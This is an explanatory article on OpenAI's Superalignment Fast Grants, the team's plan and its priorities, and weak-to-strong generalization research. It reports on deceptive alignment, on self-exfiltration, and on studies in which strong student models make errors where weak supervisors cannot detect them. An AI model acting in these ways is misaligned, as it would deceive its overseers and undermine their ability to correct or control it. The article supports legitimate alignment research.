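# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and Their Research Priorities

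## The Superalignment team and its plan

In December 2023, OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme to fund outside research on AI alignment, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The programme focused on the hardest version of the problem, which is aligning systems much more capable than the people who supervise them. In its call for applications, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI said such systems could arrive within ten years. The call came from the company's Superalignment team, which was set up in July 2023 and dissolved in May 2024. The team drew most of the research topics in the call from its own plan.

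### What human feedback can and cannot teach

In 2023 the usual way to align a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the output they prefer from several that a model produces. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method worked well. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early product of RLHF, to an ordinary pretrained model 100 times its size. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

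Training on human ratings depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. The grants call gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody can read all of it and reliably say whether it is safe to run, but the rater still has to make a choice, and the model is trained on it.

Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, described the problem with training a model on human ratings in an August 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Raters reward answers they believe, including some false ones, and cannot reliably reward true answers they cannot confirm. When they correct code, the model might learn to avoid bugs in general or only the bugs humans find, since both fit the training data equally well. The ratings also show which bugs raters catch and which they miss, and a model trying to plant a security hole could use that information.

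### Deceptive alignment

That last possibility is an instance of deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals behaves as its trainers want because they are training or watching it. Leike described the team's job as distinguishing a system whose goal is to do what people intend from one that acts that way only when people are looking.

Good behaviour under observation cannot distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one, because both behave well when watched. RLHF cannot separate them either, since it adjusts a model according to outputs that raters see, and both models produce the same outputs there. More tests of the same kind add little unless the model cannot tell that it is being tested. Researchers do have some advantages over people who interrogate a human liar. They can inspect and alter a model's internals, erase its memory and ask it the same question in many different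 settings. Leike acknowledged that consistency checks alone might leave them with a very coherent liar.

In 2023 this was mostly a forecast. Leike thought the models of the day knew too little about their own situation, including that they were language models in training, to deceive anyone in this way. A footnote to the team's founding announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), listed models' inability to detect and undermine supervision among the assumptions that could fail in future. By September 2026 the concern had become more prominent. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called it crucial that future systems hold human values whether or not they believe humans are supervising them.

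Leike worried more about not knowing whether a system was aligned than about failing to align it, because nobody would deploy a system that everyone agreed was misaligned. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he described the case that worried him, in which a capable system is probably fine, but a few experts still object and the company loses a hypothetical billion dollars for every week it waits.

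### The team announced in July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and then its chief scientist. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, by which they meant AI far beyond human ability. They required any solution to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

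Leike chose the deadline as a compromise. It was ambitious, but he thought the team might meet it, and it was early enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly. On the podcast AXRP, he said he wanted to know after two years which techniques would work, and to have the main tool mostly finished after three. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. The host, Daniel Filan, mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave 15%, but that figure was for success within four years, which is harder.

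The team was small, with about 20 people and perhaps 30 expected by the end of the year, but its compute drew attention. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. Leike explained that this meant 20% of everything the company had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had on order. Later purchases didn't count, so the pledge would shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Some accounts left out this condition. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14*, for example, described the team as armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute. Other groups at OpenAI might also spend part of the pledged compute scaling up methods that the team had developed. Even so, Leike thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. Press reports after the team's end questioned whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

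He wanted that much compute because he expected AI to do most of the work. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, a roughly human-level AI system that OpenAI would align and then run in very large numbers to do further alignment research. Leike divided the work it would take over into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected others to automate anyway. The second, which the team focused on automating, was deciding which experiments were worth running in a field whose experts disagree about almost everything. If machines did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, the same few people could produce a hundred or a thousand times as much research.

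Leike told 80,000 Hours that models able to do machine learning research were coming whether or not OpenAI built them. His team's task was to make such a model trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment research, not to make it smarter. A misaligned model could recommend techniques that looked sound but gave it, or its successors, more power.

Leike said he had no idea how to align a vastly superhuman system directly, and he hoped to avoid having to. Instead, humans would align a system about as capable as themselves, that system would work out how to align the next generation, and so on, with people checking the results at each step.

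### Training, validation and a stress test

According to the announcement, aligning the first automated researcher would require a training method that still works on tasks people cannot judge, a way to validate the resulting model, and a stress test of the whole procedure.

The team had two ideas for training. The first, scalable oversight, means using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. For example, a second model might point out a bug in the code, which a person can confirm far more easily than find. Since people will never check everything, the team also wanted to understand generalization, or how a model trained on easier tasks with human supervision behaves on hard tasks without it.

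Validation meant searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of deception or hidden plans inside the model. Leike insisted on keeping the validation methods out of training. If developers train a model until their lie detector stops going off, the model may have stopped lying or may have learned to lie in ways the detector misses, and they can no longer use the detector to find out which. He suggested rotating the methods. The team could train one model with scalable oversight and check it with generalization methods, then train another the other way round and compare the two models' answers.

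For the stress test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

The December grants call did not sort its priorities under these three headings, but they fit without much forcing.

| Priority in the grants call | Part of the plan | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalable oversight | Training | AI help for people judging complex outputs |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Training | What a strong model learns from a supervisor weaker than itself |
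| Interpretability | Validation | Study of a model's internals, for instance to build a lie detector |
| Adversarial robustness | Validation | Search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | Validation | Whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer reflects how it reached the answer |
| Honesty | Training and validation | Whether a model says what it internally represents as true |
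| Evals and testbeds | Validation and stress test | Tests for bad behaviour, and settings in which to try out the tests |

Generalization fits the plan least closely. Leike said it could be used for training or validation, depending on the set-up. Chain-of-thought faithfulness does not appear in the July announcement.

### The objection that the helper is already dangerous

OpenAI had acknowledged the most obvious objection a year before the team existed. Its 2022 post on alignment research said that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case the company would get little help from them. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, published in July 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that a human-level alignment researcher is a general intelligence that can also do human-level research on making AI more capable.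 The first step of the plan therefore contains much of the problem that the later steps are supposed to solve. He also distrusted the chain of successors, comparing it to a game of telephone in which each generation passes its flaws to the next.

On AXRP, Filan objected to Leike that an AI useful for alignment research has to be creative, plan towards goals and think well about how AI systems go wrong, a combination that sounds dangerous in itself. He asked what would be left for OpenAI to solve if it could make such a system safe.

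Leike answered that the danger depends on which skills models develop first, which is an empirical question. He was concerned about coherent lying and self-exfiltration, not broad factual knowledge. In self-exfiltration, a model copies itself out of the company's control by breaking through security or persuading an engineer to help. Developers can measure these skills and compare them with how much a model helps with research. When 80,000 Hours asked what would happen if the dangerous skills came first, he said there was a lot of uncertainty but he was "pretty optimistic" about getting much useful work out of models before then.

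Leike also denied that the system needed long-term goals. People could give it small, self-contained jobs, such as suggesting next experiments for a finished paper, and combine the results. Filan objected that this was hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the research, because choosing the next experiment well requires considering the whole project. Leike replied that the model's instructions could include the wider aim, while in training a human would rate each suggestion without waiting years to see how the project turned out. This keeps long-term outcomes out of the training signal but does less to address Filan's underlying worry. A model that is good at judging what serves a four-year project still has to understand the project, and that understanding is part of what made the system sound dangerous.

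Leike's argument about lost capability was stronger. Breaking work into small steps makes a model less capable than it could be, and a company selling a chatbot might not accept that loss. An automated researcher does not have to compete in a market and only has to be useful to OpenAI. In an earlier essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he listed other restrictions that such a system could work under: no internet connection, no persistent memory, and even deliberate damage to its knowledge of subjects it did not need. He admitted that these would not contain a very smart system that tried to break out.

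He said that superintelligence itself would still be left to solve. It would handle every kind of task, whereas the researcher handled only one kind, and people would want far stronger assurance than experiments can give, perhaps mathematical guarantees.

Much of this rests on the premise that checking alignment research is easier than producing it. Leike's essay cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. But the conference rejects roughly three papers in four, so committees choosing at random at that rate would still agree a little over 60% of the time. Leike also pointed out that malicious work is harder to check than honest work, and a deceptively aligned researcher would produce malicious work. The later essay *Can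 we safely automate alignment research* gives some grounds for optimism about the experimental side of the field. That side resembles normal science, where people have a fairly good record of telling sound work from unsound.

The evidence since 2023 has not clearly supported Leike's view of the order in which AI skills would arrive. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. OpenAI was still working towards an automated AI researcher that it could use on the alignment problem, and in his view no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, took a similar view of the move from human-level to superhuman systems, which was always going to be the hardest step to test. In a June 2026 interview that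 Reed (2026) summarised, he thought AI companies' alignment plans might work, but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working after that step.

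## How the grants programme worked

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI invited outside researchers to work on the Superalignment team's problems. It especially wanted to attract people who were new to alignment, and told them the field had "lots of low-hanging fruit". On the programme's page, OpenAI called steering AI systems much smarter than people "a solvable machine learning problem".

### Terms

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants did not need previous experience in alignment. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline. OpenAI did not say in the call how long a grant would last, but UTS's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*,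 a listing for researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, gave the length as one to two years.

The $10 million total would have paid for five grants of the largest size, a hundred of the smallest, or 66 fellowships. OpenAI did not announce how it would divide the money.

In its FAQ, OpenAI advised applicants to keep the main application short and to describe their background, what they planned to do and why it mattered for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work). Successful applicants had to send OpenAI a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end of the grant.

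In return, OpenAI said it would invite grantees to a shared Slack workspace with its researchers and others in the field, and it planned to hold office hours. It hoped to continue the fellowship after the first year if things went well. It also generally hoped to pay the compute money directly to students instead of through their universities, so that the students could decide how to use it. Much of this depended on OpenAI's researchers having time for the grantees. About two months after the date by which it had promised decisions, OpenAI dissolved the team that had made the offer.

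### The abandoned prizes

A few days before the launch, OpenAI still planned to spend some of the money on prizes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk dated 9 December that previewed the team's first paper, team researcher Collin Burns said OpenAI would offer $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year (Burns, 2023). According to a note above the transcript, OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. The two sums come to a little over $9 million, most of the $10 million in the call.

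The change from prizes to grants probably helped newcomers. To win a prize, researchers have to fund and finish the work first, which is easier for people who already have a salary and access to computers. A grant pays them in advance, but the funder takes the risk that nothing useful comes of it. Weak-to-strong generalization also no longer had money reserved for it, since the grants covered every area of the team's research.

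### Eric Schmidt's share

OpenAI did not say how much of the money came from Schmidt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the OpenAI researcher listed first among the call's contributors, wrote on launch day that he was excited to have made the programme happen and "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support".

The most specific claim about Schmidt's share comes from a comment on Yadav's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. The commenter wrote that at least half the funding came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation that Schmidt founded, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the grants, but cited no source. Half would be $5 million. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows contributions of $5,023,159 to the company's nonprofit parent, up from $1,611 the year before, but the public copy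 does not name the donor.

Schmidt had supported similar projects. Stiffman (2023) reported in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* that Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, were among the donors to the original Fast Grants programme for COVID-19 research. Schmidt was also one of four philanthropic partners in the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced jointly in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. The fund had more than $10 million for research on testing and evaluating the most capable AI models.

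### The research priorities

OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first, then interpretability, then scalable oversight. A fourth item covered "many other research directions", including honesty, chain-of-thought faithfulness, adversarial robustness, and evals and testbeds.

The call gave no reason for the order of its topics, and the last was broad enough to cover almost any technical work on alignment. But the first was the team's newest line of research. Burns, Aschenbrenner and their colleague Pavel Izmailov had all worked on that research and contributed to the call.

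Aschenbrenner later explained why he favoured generalization in *IIIc. Superalignment*, an essay in Situational Awareness that he wrote after leaving OpenAI. He expected scalable oversight to help a lot when a model's work was too long or complicated for people to check. He was less optimistic about work that people could not understand at all, such as quantum physics invented by a model whose supervisors knew only Newtonian physics. He thought generalization might still help there, because it does not require people to supervise the hardest problems. He admitted that he might be biased because he had helped introduce the approach.

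He was also cautious about the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a whole network. He considered it a moonshot and did not include it in his default plan. The call's example, an AI lie detector, was a narrower goal.

### The original Fast Grants

xAGI Labs' *12/14/2023* (2023), a news digest for the day of the launch, reports that Patrick Collison's Fast Grants inspired the programme. OpenAI's call does not mention the earlier programme, but the shared name and donor make the connection likely.

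Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen started Fast Grants in April 2020, when leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on COVID-19. *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, a 2021 essay by the founders published by a16z, describes an application form that took less than 30 minutes to complete. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications. At least three reviewers read each funded application, but they did not all have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, 10 to 20 people typically review a successful application, and a decision takes 200 to 600 days.

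OpenAI kept the short application and the light reporting, but changed who could apply.

| | Fast Grants, 2020 | Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | More than $50 million | $10 million |
| Size of a grant | $10,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 to $2 million, or a $150,000 fellowship |
| Who could apply | Scientists running their own labs or research programmes and already working on COVID-19 | Labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students, with or without alignment experience |
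| Time to a decision | 48 hours in the first round, two weeks later on | Up to four weeks after the deadline |
| Reporting | A paragraph every month and open-access preprints | A short email every quarter and public results at the end |

OpenAI's version was also slower. Someone who applied on the first day waited 66 days for the deadline and then up to 28 more for an answer. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, which also borrowed from Fast Grants, took 16 days from deadline to final decision in one of its competitions, according to its head of challenges in Marginal Revolution's *The Continuing Influence of Fast Grants* (2024).

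Alignment researchers could already get a fairly quick funding decision elsewhere. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many small AI safety projects, had a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. But the fund's 327 grants in that period totalled $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. OpenAI's smallest grant was more than twice that average, so for people in the field, the size of the grants was more of a change than the speed of the decisions.

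### Speed and newcomers

When the founders of Fast Grants surveyed their recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. The founders thought it quite possible, though, that most recipients would eventually have found the money elsewhere. Their best guess was that the programme had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

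Six months matters a great deal in a pandemic, but whether it matters as much in alignment depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. The team was working to a deadline of mid-2027. If a funder had taken 600 days, the slow end of the NIH's range, to decide on the same applications, the applicants would have heard back in October 2025, after more than half of the team's four years had passed.

The argument for bringing in newcomers was that alignment had become more like ordinary machine learning. Burns told his audience that experiments on weak-to-strong generalization needed little compute or set-up, and that people could contribute without knowing much about alignment. He thought they could "do much better than us". If he was right, even a small grant to a good researcher from another field could achieve a lot. But he was recruiting for his own project, and his points about compute and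 ease do not show that newcomers could make equally quick progress on the programme's other priorities.

### Objections

Quick decisions leave less time to spot weak proposals. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, cites press reports from 2020 in which several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that reviewing the COVID-19 grants so hastily could produce well-constructed studies.

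The founders of the original COVID-19 Fast Grants had partly protected themselves by accepting only people who already ran COVID-19 research. OpenAI could not set a similar limit because it wanted to recruit newcomers. Its reviewers also had a harder job because it is easier to tell whether a saliva test detects a virus than whether an idea will help align a system that nobody has built yet.

Reviewers who are short of time may also rely on an applicant's reputation. The founders of Fast Grants gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution and expected to find good work outside the most famous universities, but a large share of their grants went to people at the top twenty. They took this as evidence that even scientists at the best universities were short of money, but it could also mean that their reviewers preferred familiar names.

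More careful screening also takes up researchers' time. In the same survey, 57% of recipients said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. The founders thought some failed projects were a sign that a funder was taking enough risks. OpenAI's four weeks were a reasonable compromise, although a short application from somebody new to the field still gives a reviewer little information.

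A more serious problem was OpenAI's control over the agenda. The company was building the systems that might prove dangerous, had its own plan for making them safe, and now chose which outside researchers to fund to work on that plan's problems. Anyone who thought the plan failed at its first step, as Zvi Mowshowitz did, would have had to fit the argument under "many other research directions". The call was for technical research, so it did not cover whether companies should build superintelligence at all.

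Stiffman reported similar concerns about the donors behind the original Fast Grants. Some observers worried about a handful of wealthy technology figures steering more of science. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, had heard from scientists who saw these donors' projects as part of the technology industry's fixation with disruption.

Grantees had some independence because OpenAI required them to publish their results whatever they found. But a fellow who hoped for a second year of funding had a reason not to annoy the company. One way to avoid this problem is to let someone else run the fund. OpenAI later did this with $7.5 million, which it gave to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

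A reasonable argument for letting a lab choose the topics is that its researchers see problems in new models before anyone outside does. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that science had lacked a culture of experimenting with how to choose projects, and he welcomed donors who tried. He also said that many efforts to improve science were well intended but lacked good evidence that they worked. OpenAI did not explain in its call how it would judge whether its own experiment had succeeded.

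The grants were small compared with the compute OpenAI had promised its own team, but $10 million was a lot of money for researchers outside the large labs. The Long-Term Future Fund had recommended $13.0 million in grants over 16 months, and OpenAI was offering about three-quarters of that in a single round. OpenAI's control over the agenda is more of a concern because a sum it could easily afford was large enough to influence what other people in the field chose to study.

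## Supervising a stronger model: weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight

The two training priorities in the grants call, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, both address the problem of supervisors who cannot judge a model's work. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to improve the supervision, while those working on weak-to-strong generalization assume it will be poor and look for ways to make a strong model do better than the labels it learns from. A developer could use both, since better supervision leaves a smaller gap for generalization to close.

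Nobody in 2023 had a broadly superhuman model on which to test either idea. So in their December 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues on the Superalignment team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

### The experiment

The experiment takes three training runs:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
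2. The supervisor labels the other half, making some mistakes. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows how well the large model can do with perfect supervision.

They test all three models on new questions and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

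PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student has closed 20 of them, so the PGR is 0.67. The PGR would be 0 if the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it matched the ceiling model despite learning from bad labels.

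A student model can fit its supervisor's labels in two ways. It can learn to predict what the supervisor would answer, mistakes included, or it can learn to answer the question correctly, which also fits most of the labels and would let it outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped that pretraining would favour the second. A model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the developers want, and imperfect labels may be enough for that.

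The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. It tested them on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which the team made from 22 standard language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling on data used for ChatGPT, which is the closest of the three to real alignment work because it is a step in RLHF.

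### What the students learned

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | Most successful fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss, which raised PGR to nearly 0.8 in the widest gap |
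| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Results were worst on the most important task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. In chess, some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than they had without any fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had reduced skill they already had. PGR does not show this loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

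Part of the trouble was that students gradually learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. But finding the peak requires the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

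### The confidence loss

The team's most effective fix was to reward the student for trusting its own judgement. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a penalty for departing from the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target, and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets.

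The formula in effect trains the student towards a blend of the supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1, which rounds to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning sets the target at 0.6, which pushes the student to switch its answer to "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.15, so the student can keep answering "no". The team started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, which let the weak labels establish the task early in training.

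With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. For small students, the loss made results slightly worse.

The loss risks strengthening whatever answer the student already favors, right or wrong. It also relied on knowing the proportion of "yes" answers in the data. The team had balanced its datasets evenly, so it set the rounding threshold to count exactly half of each batch as "yes". Nearly all code is harmless, so someone training a model to spot dangerous code would have an unbalanced dataset and would need to estimate the true proportion from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues reported negative results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced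 data.

They also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one, as in the Superalignment plan's chain of successors but on a small scale. Bootstrapping clearly helped in chess, where ordinary fine-tuning worked across small gaps between supervisor and student but failed across large ones. It helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling. The chess result gives some support to the plan's gradual approach, but the chess task has a single right answer that an engine can check.

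### How much a small model resembles a human supervisor

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem.

The first is that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a smaller model's. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, and it could do well in training just by doing that. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting smaller models, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors.

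The team tested an extreme version of this worry by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. The student could then imitate its supervisor just by reading. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8, that method's best result, to 0.046.

Human supervisors won't print the answer next to every question, but other experiments in the paper support the same conclusion. The team made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes, but on different questions. When the mistakes were random, students could ignore them and do far better than their labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student hardly improved on it. A student's performance therefore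 depends on how easy the mistakes are to learn as well as how many there are, and nobody knows what human mistakes about superhuman work will look like. The team suggested checking the results with real people, for example by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models.

The second difference is that pretraining may already have shown the student how to do the task. The internet has many science questions with answers written by people who were good at the subject. It would not contain knowledge that no human has, and a model that worked out such knowledge for itself might hold it in a form that is harder to elicit.

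To test this in image recognition, the team had AlexNet, a weak classifier from 2012, supervise DINO, a family of much stronger vision models that learn from pictures without any labels. The PGR was about 0.5. This is good evidence that weak supervision can bring out a skill that a model has never seen anyone demonstrate. But people easily recognise everyday objects, so the result is weaker evidence about skills beyond human reach.

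The most important of the further assumptions listed in the paper's appendix is that pretrained models are not deceptively aligned. The researchers expected these models to be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and wanted to use their abilities before building anything that acts on its own. If a pretrained model did have its own goals, good results with well-behaved student models would give little reassurance. The researchers also assumed that the knowledge they drew out of a model would either hold up when another model was trained to satisfy it or not need to. They did not test this, because the reward-modelling experiment stops once the reward model exists, before reinforcement learning could exploit its errors.

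### Misbehaviour the supervisor cannot see

A student model can score well on average and still fail systematically in ways that matter. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, asked whether strong models might behave well only in cases their supervisors understand.

The researchers used small supervisor models to train larger student models to prefer harmless responses, and then gave the students a conflicting goal. In one version, the student got an extra reward for choosing a harmful response whenever it already leaned towards one. In another, it learned from data about helpfulness at the same time. In both versions, students got some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The researchers counted a case as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model assigned the right answer at least 75% confidence. Their deception score is the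 share of new mistakes made on cases known to the student but not to the supervisor. If the conflicting goal causes 100 new mistakes and 40 are on such cases, the score is 0.4.

In the reward-modelling experiments, which used models from GPT-2 up to one with 6.7 billion parameters, every score was about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, mainly with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Some increase is expected, because there are more cases where a stronger student has knowledge that its supervisor lacks, but the scores grew faster than the number of those cases. The pattern also appeared with newer models and when the students were given only the supervisor's preferred response in each comparison, without its confidence.

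Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students can detect what their supervisors don't know and exploit it, but "deception" seems too strong a word for what they measured. Where a supervisor is unsure, its labels are close to 50% or often wrong, so they do little to train the student toward the harmless response, and a competing goal can easily override it. This would happen even if the student represented nothing about its supervisor. When the researchers kept only the labels that the supervisor had got right with high confidence, the scores did not improve. The simpler explanation also predicts this result, because the remaining data contain nothing to oppose the competing goal in the cases the supervisor doesn't know.

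The result may matter more than the explanation to someone relying on the method. The mistakes occur mostly where the supervisor is least able to notice them, and more of them occur there as the student gets stronger. Passing the supervision through an intermediate-sized model reduced the problem somewhat but did not remove it.

An explicitly misaligned weak supervisor could also pass its misalignment on to a strong model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns of this risk but leaves testing it to future work. That gap is serious for a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next.

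### Theory and new datasets

Theoretical work since 2023 has explained some of what Burns and colleagues saw. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ties the student's expected advantage over its supervisor to how much the two disagree. The analysis also suggests that more confident predictions can help the student, which fits the success of the confidence loss. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied two small neural networks on artificial data. It found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose some of the benefit if training goes on too long.

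The OpenAI experiments showed the same rise and fall. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and adds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and that its confidence in its answers must match how often they are right. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reviews earlier work that found early stopping essential when the student is much larger than its supervisor. These results help explain weak-to-strong generalization, but they come mostly from models far simpler than GPT-4, and the advice to stop early doesn't specify when a developer should stop training.

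Results are less favourable when students are tested on new datasets. Most experiments test a student on the same kind of questions it was trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one human-preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differed in prompts, style and rating method. The supervisors had one to two billion parameters and the students had eight billion.

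Performance on the original dataset was a poor predictor of performance on others. In one case, an ordinary student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another. In a second case, a student trained with the confidence loss reached a PGR of more than 15 on the original dataset but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different one.

A PGR of 15 is possible when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling model. If the supervisor scores 80.0%, the ceiling model 80.1% and the student 81.5%, the PGR is 15, although all three scores are within two points of each other. The measure works well when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is wide but is nearly meaningless in cases like this one, so readers should be wary of a PGR reported without the underlying accuracies.

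Le and colleagues think that training on weak labels pulls the student away from the general knowledge it gained in pretraining and towards the quirks of one dataset. They added a penalty that grows as the student's internal activity drifts from that of the original pretrained model. This gave the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but still left one student 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. Failures like this are a bigger problem than a modest average score for a reward model that has to handle every kind of request.

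### Learning without a supervisor

If a strong model needs labels only to indicate which ability to use, it might not need a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by having pretrained models produce their own training labels. Burns and Leike, both by then at Anthropic, were co-authors.

The algorithm searches for a coherent set of labels. It scores each set by how well the model can predict every label from all the others, and subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. It begins with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that improve the score and, early in the search, accepts some that don't, to avoid getting stuck.

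Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones at checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. They beat models trained on labels from paid human raters at judging which response was more helpful and harmless. The most relevant test for superalignment was guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, because language models are much better at this than people. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on the true answers, while training on examples labelled by people failed to bring out the model's full ability.

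The researchers then used the method to build a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's regular human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

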